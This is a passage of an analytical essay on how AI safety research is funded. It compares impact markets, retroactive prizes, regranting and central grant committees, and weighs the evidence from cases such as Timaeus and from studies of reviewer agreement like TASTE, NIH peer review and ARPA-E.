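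Even this overstates how much interest there was. Halfway through, Manifund had to rescue its impact market with what was in effect a small regranting programme. It gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, using money from Anton Makiievskyi, who later funded the grantmaking.ai round. Makiievskyi gave one of them another $5,000 after reading his careful comments. The volunteers directed about $17,000, a third of the total. Most enjoyed it, but some found the market extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being asked to look for a profit.

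The market also started with a weaker set of projects, because Alexander had already funded the obviously good ones. Investors had to find good projects he had missed, which is supposed to be the point of an impact market but is harder than choosing from the full list.

The buyers were due to pay in 2025. That October, Alexander announced 42 new grants in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), but wrote, "I haven't gotten to the impact certificates yet." There is no sign that he or any of the other four has bought one since, and the LTFF closed in August 2026. Nobody had guaranteed a purchase, but people who invested in spring 2024 have waited more than two and a half years, and they would have good reason to pay less for a certificate next time.

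### Optimism and Filecoin

Optimism's programme, now paused, tested retroactive funding on a much larger scale but without investors. Selected voters divided tokens among projects that had already helped Optimism's network.

Cervone's *Reflections on Filecoin's first round of RetroPGF* compares Optimism's rounds with a similar one run by Filecoin, a data-storage network. Filecoin's voters gave nearly 200,000 FIL, the network's currency, to 99 of 106 eligible projects. Each voter had 100 votes, and most gave many projects one, two or three votes each. As a result, the top project received 4,365 FIL, only about twice as much as a typical one. Optimism's third round spread its funding less evenly than Filecoin's round, but more evenly than Optimism's second.

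If certificates had existed for Filecoin's projects, an investor would have gained little by finding the best one. In the 2023 forecasting round, by contrast, three of the 18 projects received 83% of the payments. Cervone argues that Filecoin's projects must have differed far more in impact than in rewards, because some had needed vastly more work. This argument isn't conclusive, because a small tool can be more useful than a huge one, but it would be surprising if so many projects were almost equally valuable.

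Paying projects similar amounts also favours small teams. A team that does 72 months of work and receives 5,000 FIL would earn 69 FIL per month of work, while a smaller team that does 36 months and receives 4,000 FIL would earn 111. Cervone found the same pattern in Optimism's rounds.

Filecoin's applicants gave voters 886 links as evidence, but apart from records of software code, these were too varied to compare. At least three teams claimed credit for the same pieces of software. Cervone recommends standard measures for each type of work and clearer limits on what each team can claim. This could work well for software, where records of code and use already exist, but would be harder for AI safety research.

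### Prizes for corrigibility research

AI safety now has a small retroactive funding programme. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages for Lightcone Infrastructure, supports research on building AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. It awarded $27,000 in prizes for existing work in July 2026 and another $48,000 in September, according to Manifund, and hopes to award more than $60,000 in December.

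The fund also makes ordinary grants, and in its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Combining grants with prizes makes sense because the grants support people who need money before they can start, and the prizes reward good work that nobody thought to fund. The fund has no certificates or investors, so it avoids most of the complications Manifund had.

Researchers have seen the fund pay twice within a few months, which may encourage them to do more of this work. Investors in impact markets have had no such reassurance. It is too early to tell whether anyone has started a project in the hope of a prize.

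### Why the small trials didn't prove the idea

Manifund originally planned to demonstrate the value of impact markets in small trials and then expand. In its review of 2023, Manifund thought the certificates worked as intended, but it hadn't found a use for them that people really wanted. It considered the final buyer the hardest participant to recruit. By May 2024, it still hadn't found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

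In 2026 Chen wrote that the plan had failed. He had recently proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano, Alexander and Habryka, and nobody signed up. In his view, a market isn't worth the complication when so little money is involved. Few people have the skills of a good start-up investor, and those who do have little reason to spend hours studying a project to make a few hundred dollars.

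This plausibly explains the lack of investors, but it also makes the idea hard to test. A large market needs a funder to commit millions of dollars, and funders would first want evidence from smaller markets. Chen hopes that AI will make it cheaper to work out what unusual projects are worth. He still believes that markets are the best method known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale.

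For now, he suggests that founders get many of the same benefits by setting up ordinary companies or public benefit corporations, which have a stated social purpose. A fund like AISTOF could buy shares early, as it has in Seldon Labs. Later, a larger funder such as Coefficient Giving could pay the company a prize for good work, commit in advance to buying what it produces, or buy out the early investors for more than they paid.

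Large funders are already investing in companies, though for different reasons. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that by default it would donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its AI policy work independent of any financial interest. The foundation's website says that these investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. A philanthropic funder can therefore take part in the early stage of Chen's scheme, but this doesn't show that it would later pay early investors for a project's social benefits.

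A company that gives its work away would still depend on such a payment, so incorporating doesn't solve the problem of finding a final buyer. Incorporating helps most when a company also has paying customers, but investors may then push it towards what those customers want, even if other work would do more for safety. Chen acknowledges that much of the best AI safety work happens at nonprofits such as METR and MATS, which have no shares to sell. For these nonprofits, Manifund plans to begin with play-money demonstrations, publishing its estimates of what different funders and projects have achieved and hoping that donors will come to trust those estimates.

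## Do decentralized grantmakers pick better grants?

Counting successful grants doesn't show whether regrantors choose better than central funds, because the two rarely choose from the same applications. A regrantor whose grants mostly succeed may have good judgement, or may know several strong researchers who would have done well with any funder. A central fund with a worse record may have funded harder projects.

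### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, both kinds of funder would review the same applications without knowing what the other had decided. Suppose 500 people apply. Both funders would support 50 of them, and each would also support another 50 whom the other would reject. The comparison depends on the 100 applicants they disagree about, so the organizers would have to fund all 100, including projects that one of the funders considers a waste of money.

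A few years later, judges with no stake in either funder would score the results without knowing which funder had picked each project. They would have to track down the projects that produced nothing as carefully as the famous ones.

The test would also have to be large. If 10% of one funder's choices became big successes and 5% of the other's did, the test would need about 435 disputed grants from each funder to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the rates above, finding that many would take more than 4,000 applications. The grantmaking.ai round received 581, and Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants by mid-2026. Scoring every project on a scale would require fewer grants, but it might miss the rare successes that matter most.

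Finally, the test should include the cost of each decision. By the earlier estimates, a Manifund regrantor spends about an hour per $1,700 granted, and a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving about an hour per $15,000. If an hour is worth $100, regrants have to be about 5% better per dollar to offset the extra time. This leaves out the time of managers, payment staff and applicants, which probably costs more at a foundation. Regrantors' hours count even when nobody pays for them, because many regrantors would otherwise be doing safety research.

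Nobody has run a fair test of whether decentralized grantmakers pick better AI safety grants. The Future Fund compared three routes, but its own staff judged them after about four months, and each route had different applicants.

MATS has compared central and individual judgements of the same people, but for places on its training programme rather than for grants. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 cohort. An AI model graded their materials, and individual mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted from those who got through. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) looks at 393 applicants who also took an optional test of research judgement. In pairs of one applicant whom mentors had ranked and one whom they hadn't, the ranked applicant had the higher central score 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for the optional test was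 similar, at 63%.

So mentors with discretion choose quite differently from a central scoring system. Part of the gap arises because MATS had already removed the applicants with the lowest scores, which makes any score look less predictive among those who remain. The analysis doesn't cover how the fellows did afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the mentors chose better or worse than the scoring system would have.

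### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund's strongest evidence for its regrantors' judgement is Timaeus, which began as a six-month project on how structure develops inside AI models during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, and SFF gave it $455,000 that autumn. Coefficient Giving gave it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far.

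Manifund (2026) calculated what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. About half of Resolution's founding team seemed to come from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute. To be conservative, Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of the grant, or $32 million. Timaeus had raised $599,700 in 2023, so the return was 53-fold. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had given to all projects since the programme began.

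The result depends heavily on the 20%:

| Share of Resolution's grant credited to Timaeus | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| 20% | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| 13.6% | 36-fold | $5.2 million |
| 10% | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| 5% | 13-fold | $1.9 million |

If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the value of this one grant no longer covers the cost of the whole programme. Manifund itself suggested that Geoffrey Irving, a Resolution co-founder from outside Timaeus, might deserve a lot of the credit.

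Manifund also assumed that Timaeus sold the same share of its impact every year, and treated each year's donations as one funding round. Start-ups usually raise money by issuing new shares, which reduces earlier investors' stakes. If Timaeus had issued 15% of its shares to new investors in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept about 61% of their original stake. The $143,000 would then be worth $4.7 million, less than the programme's total, even with 20% of the credit. The original figure holds if the founders sold only shares they already owned.

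A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes the same 53-fold return for everyone who gave to Timaeus in 2023, so SFF's $455,000 would have grown to about $24 million. SFF's recommenders work part-time, but they judge a shared set of applications in a scheduled round, which is much closer to how a central fund works than to regranting. The regrantors gave a few months before SFF did, but the calculation can't show that they chose better.

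Those months are probably most of what the regrantors added. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway. If there was an 80% chance that someone else would have launched it, the regrants account for a fifth of the $7.6 million, or about $1.5 million, plus the value of starting sooner. Manifund argues that starting sooner is worth a lot when AI is moving so fast. That may well be right, but the argument applies to any quick funder, decentralized or not.

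The $32 million also probably does not measure anything Timaeus achieved. Investors value a start-up by the profits they expect, whereas a grant covers an organization's future costs, and two equally useful organizations can have very different costs. If Resolution had needed twice as much computing power and received $320 million, the regrantors' return would have doubled without any change in the quality of Timaeus's work.

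Manifund chose this example from about 200 projects, after the Resolution grant. A true value of $7.6 million would justify the programme even if every other grant had achieved nothing, so choosing the example this way isn't a mistake in itself. But large windfalls also happen by luck. If each of 200 projects had an independent 1% chance of one, there would be an 87% chance of at least one windfall. Central funders have best cases too, and Manifund hasn't calculated the returns on those.

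Manifund has made one other estimate of this kind, a roughly 10-fold return on the $335,000 its regrantors gave Apollo Research. It based this on its own guess that Apollo's new company had raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. Its public record of regrants includes no estimated returns or other scores for the results of the remaining projects.

### What support from later funders shows

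Large funders often support a project after a regrantor has, but this doesn't necessarily show that the regrantor chose well. There are at least three explanations for the later funding, and the case of Timaeus fits all of them.

The regrantors may have had foresight. Evan Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, at MATS, so he knew things about Hoogland's ability that a stranger couldn't learn from an application. Richardson considers this the ideal situation for regranting.

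The regrantors may also have influenced the later funders. Hoogland told Manifund that other funders could easily see who was backing the work and why, and was "pretty sure" this played a significant role in getting money from SFF and others. If so, the later grants partly reflect the regrantors' reputations and aren't fully independent evidence that the regrantors chose well.

Alternatively, the regrantors and the later funders may like the same things. Two other respected researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, had also endorsed the project. SFF made its grant within months of the regrants, when there was little new research to judge, so its decision mostly shows that a second group of evaluators found the same plan promising. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants are better evidence because Timaeus had published papers by then, though everyone involved could still have shared a blind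 spot.

Hiding earlier funders' names from some later evaluators would test whether regrants influence later funding. If projects with regrants did just as well without the names, influence couldn't explain much of the later support. It is harder to tell whether regrantors showed foresight or just shared later funders' taste, and doing so would require judging the research itself. Richardson reports that Timaeus and its collaborators have published many papers, that its main idea about sudden changes during training seems correct, and that its staff have spoken at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is more direct evidence of the work's quality than the size of a later grant, though Richardson works for Manifund and admits to only a shallow understanding of the research.

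Using later grants as the measure also makes the central funder the final judge. A regrantor who backed only excellent projects that Coefficient Giving never appreciated would have a return of zero by Manifund's method, even though finding such projects is the main reason for regranting. A reader of Manifund's post suggested that large funders repay the small funders who backed a project first. This would give funders less reason to wait for one another, but, like Lightcone Commons' repayments to direct grantors, it would favour projects that later evaluators will like.

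### How often a committee's small grants succeed

One useful benchmark comes from a committee-run fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked what had become of the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 grants at least two years after they were made. Like a regranting programme, the fund often supported individuals with speculative projects, but a committee chose them. In the April round, its managers combined independent voting with discussion aimed at consensus, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019).

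| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, found it intuitively disappointing, and added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. In the table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. There was little information about six other grants, so the success rate could be anywhere from 48% if they all failed to 74% if they all succeeded.

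The lack of information was often misleading. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with no online presence had failed, then followed up on some and found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. People who had already done similar work did significantly better than those trying something new. This suggests that funding people with relevant experience is safer, but a funder who relied on this approach would miss people who can't afford to work unpaid first.

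Sempere deliberately kept the review quick, searching Google and two forums for each grantee and consulting few other people. Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. The categories are relative to what Sempere expected from each grant, so a fund that made only modest, predictable grants could score well without achieving much.

Two published examples show how hard the judgements were. The LTFF gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average audience rose from about 20,000 views to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, although nobody knew whether the videos were producing researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000, which its organizer said kept it running until it could support itself. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, but found it hard to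 evaluate without speaking Russian.

Nobody has published a similar review of all of Manifund's 2023 regrants, which are now more than two years old. Such a review would make it possible to compare the two records, though the applicants would still differ. Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor any of its large donors had already reviewed the fund's grants this way.

### How far experts agree about AI safety research

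Who picks the grants matters a great deal if experts can reliably tell good proposals from bad ones. Otherwise, a fund's results depend more on which projects it sees and how many it can afford. The best evidence on this for AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). The paper mainly tests whether AI models can judge research proposals, but this first required measuring how well people agree about them.

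They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. For each question, four researchers scored the three proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

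| Judgements included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Those made with strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Those made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Same as above, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

On an ordinary pair of proposals, these researchers agreed about as often as they would have by guessing (50%). They agreed much more often when they felt sure, but they felt strongly confident in only about 18% of the comparisons they made after discussion, and the 83% figure comes from fewer than 20 pairs.

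Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 pairs of proposals for which the judge was confident and the gap in scores was large, and estimated expert agreement on those pairs at 77%. The estimate compares scores that may come from two different people, which probably makes it slightly too low. When they used only the 50 pairs for which a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures come from clear cases, so they would be far too high for a typical funding decision.

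Two researchers can agree because both are right or because both are wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it with the same probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. If researchers share some of their mistakes, they are right less often than this.

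A panel can partly make up for weak individual judgement. If each person is right 62% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 72% of the time. This favours committees when everyone is looking at the same proposals. But five people judging one proposal could instead each judge a different one, or look for new ones.

The discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, a mistake that a second reader would often catch and a regrantor working alone might not.

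The study probably understates how well a careful grantmaker can do. A reader who commented on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The researchers also sometimes judged topics outside their specialty, and they couldn't consider who would do the work because an AI model had written all the proposals. Regrantors can talk to applicants for hours and often fund people they already know. The study leaves out this kind of personal knowledge, such as what Hubinger knew about Hoogland. The result therefore applies best to large application rounds in which evaluators read quickly, whether at a foundation or on a platform like Lightcone Commons.

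AI models can't yet replace the independent judges that a fair test would need. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choices on 60% of the final pairs.

### Review panels in science

Public science agencies have studied their own decisions for much longer and found similar disagreement. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had different reviewers examine the same applications. The outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

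*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), an earlier presentation of this work, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before their panels met. After the panels discussed the applications, it rose to 0.67 within each panel but was −0.05 between panels that had read the same applications, so discussion had not brought different panels closer together.

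This weakens a common argument for committees. Members who leave a meeting in agreement may feel they have found the right answer, even though a different committee would have agreed on something else. Averaging independent scores would at least stop one member's mistake from spreading to the others. The NIH evidence concerns long biomedical applications, and AI safety grantmakers look more closely at the people applying, but the social pressures in a meeting are probably similar.

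Reviewers' scores are also a poor guide to which funded projects will do well. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* treats this as a serious limitation now that agencies often fund only about one application in ten. The difficulty of predicting research results affects regrantors too, since nobody has shown that they do it any better than reviewers.

### Programme directors who overrule reviewers

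ARPA-E, a US energy agency, allows a more direct comparison between individual discretion and a panel. Outside experts score its proposals, but a programme director decides which to recommend and can ignore the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) covers 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, of which directors selected 31%.

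They also followed 165 finished projects, which had received $393 million. If the agency had ranked proposals by average score and funded the same number, 55% of those projects would not have been funded. Directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly. Each extra point in a proposal's highest score raised its chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while its lowest score made no clear difference. Directors also preferred proposals that reviewers called "creative", even over others with the same average score.

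This is close to how regranting is supposed to work, since one enthusiast is enough to get a project funded. Goldstein and Kearney then compared the results of projects that had low average scores with the results of the others, adjusting for programme, type of organization and award size. The margins below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Result by early 2016 | Share of all projects | Difference for projects with low scores (percentage points) | Approximate margin of error |
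|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | ±15 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | ±23 |
| Private funding, a new company, a product or similar | 32% | +3.1 | ±17 |

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that directors could fund more creative and uncertain ideas without a significant loss in short-term results. That is encouraging for individual discretion, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be large in either direction. One result was less encouraging, as projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. With 15 comparisons, though, one or two such results could easily be chance.

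The study can't show that the directors chose better than the reviewers would have, because nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. The projects had also had at most six years to produce results, and the agency aims to transform the energy system, which will take decades.

ARPA-E's directors differ from regrantors in ways that probably help them. They are full-time technical experts on three-year terms, they see every proposal in their programme, and they read an average of three outside reviews before deciding. They are more like a Coefficient Giving grantmaker with unusual freedom than a researcher who makes grants part-time. The study supports letting individuals make the final decision after they have read other people's reviews.

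People who are given discretion over grants don't always use it. According to the Good Science Project, staff at the National Science Foundation put only about 0.6% of the agency's operating budget into their discretionary grants, though they could have committed 5%. After the first few months, more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had not made any grants.

### What Fast Grants recipients reported

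Supporters of quick philanthropy often cite Fast Grants, which paid for Covid-19 research in 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, came up with it in a five-minute call, according to Fortune (2023). They worried that the NIH was moving too slowly. The first recipients had a decision within 48 hours, and later ones within two weeks.

The founders then surveyed the recipients. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 64% said their project wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. If the recipients are right, few of the grants merely replaced other money. The best-known example is Yale's SalivaDirect test, whose developers couldn't get timely funding from their own school of public health, although Yale had an endowment of more than $30 billion.

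However, the founders surveyed only grant recipients, who had reasons to be grateful. Nobody surveyed rejected applicants to find out how many had gone ahead anyway. The survey also measured whether the grants made a difference, not whether the projects were the best available. In spring 2020, most other funders were unusually slow compared with the need, so a quick AI safety funder today should expect to make less of a difference.

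Fast Grants took little work to run. The founders' a16z article, *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, estimates that 20 reviewers spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, helped by four part-time staff. Fast Grants received 4,000 applications in its first week, so the reviewers had at most 6 to 12 minutes for each, about as long as the researchers in the TASTE study had. If their judgements were as noisy as those researchers', they must have turned down many good projects.

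It was also a central fund, with its own reviewers and one pot of money, so it is evidence for speed rather than for regranting. In the survey, 78% of recipients also said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. Grants with fewer conditions would give researchers that freedom, and a central funder can offer them as easily as a regrantor can.

### Crowds and experts

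*Wisdom or Madness?* (Mollick and Nanda, 2015) is one of the few studies that compare crowds and experts on the same projects. Mollick and Nanda asked national experts to evaluate theatre projects that had sought money on the largest crowdfunding site, where many people each give a small amount. They found that the crowd and the experts mostly agreed. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project the experts would have rejected. Those projects turned out about as well as the ones both groups liked.

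This suggests that a second route to funding can support good projects that experts would miss, without lowering average quality. The same hope motivates Manifund's public marketplace, where a project can go ahead once enough small donors like it.

But people who fund a play are often its future audience, so their enthusiasm is direct evidence that someone wants it. Donors to AI safety don't use the research they pay for, and many would struggle to tell whether it had succeeded. A crowd also combines many opinions, whereas a regrantor has only one. The theatre results therefore apply better to projects that supporters can judge for themselves, such as a newsletter or a film, than to technical research.

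Like the ARPA-E study, this one has results only for funded projects. Crowds did not fund most of the plays that only the experts would have chosen, and ARPA-E did not fund the proposals that only its reviewers liked. To compare the two methods properly, a funder would have to pay for projects it had already decided to reject, which few donors are likely to want to do.
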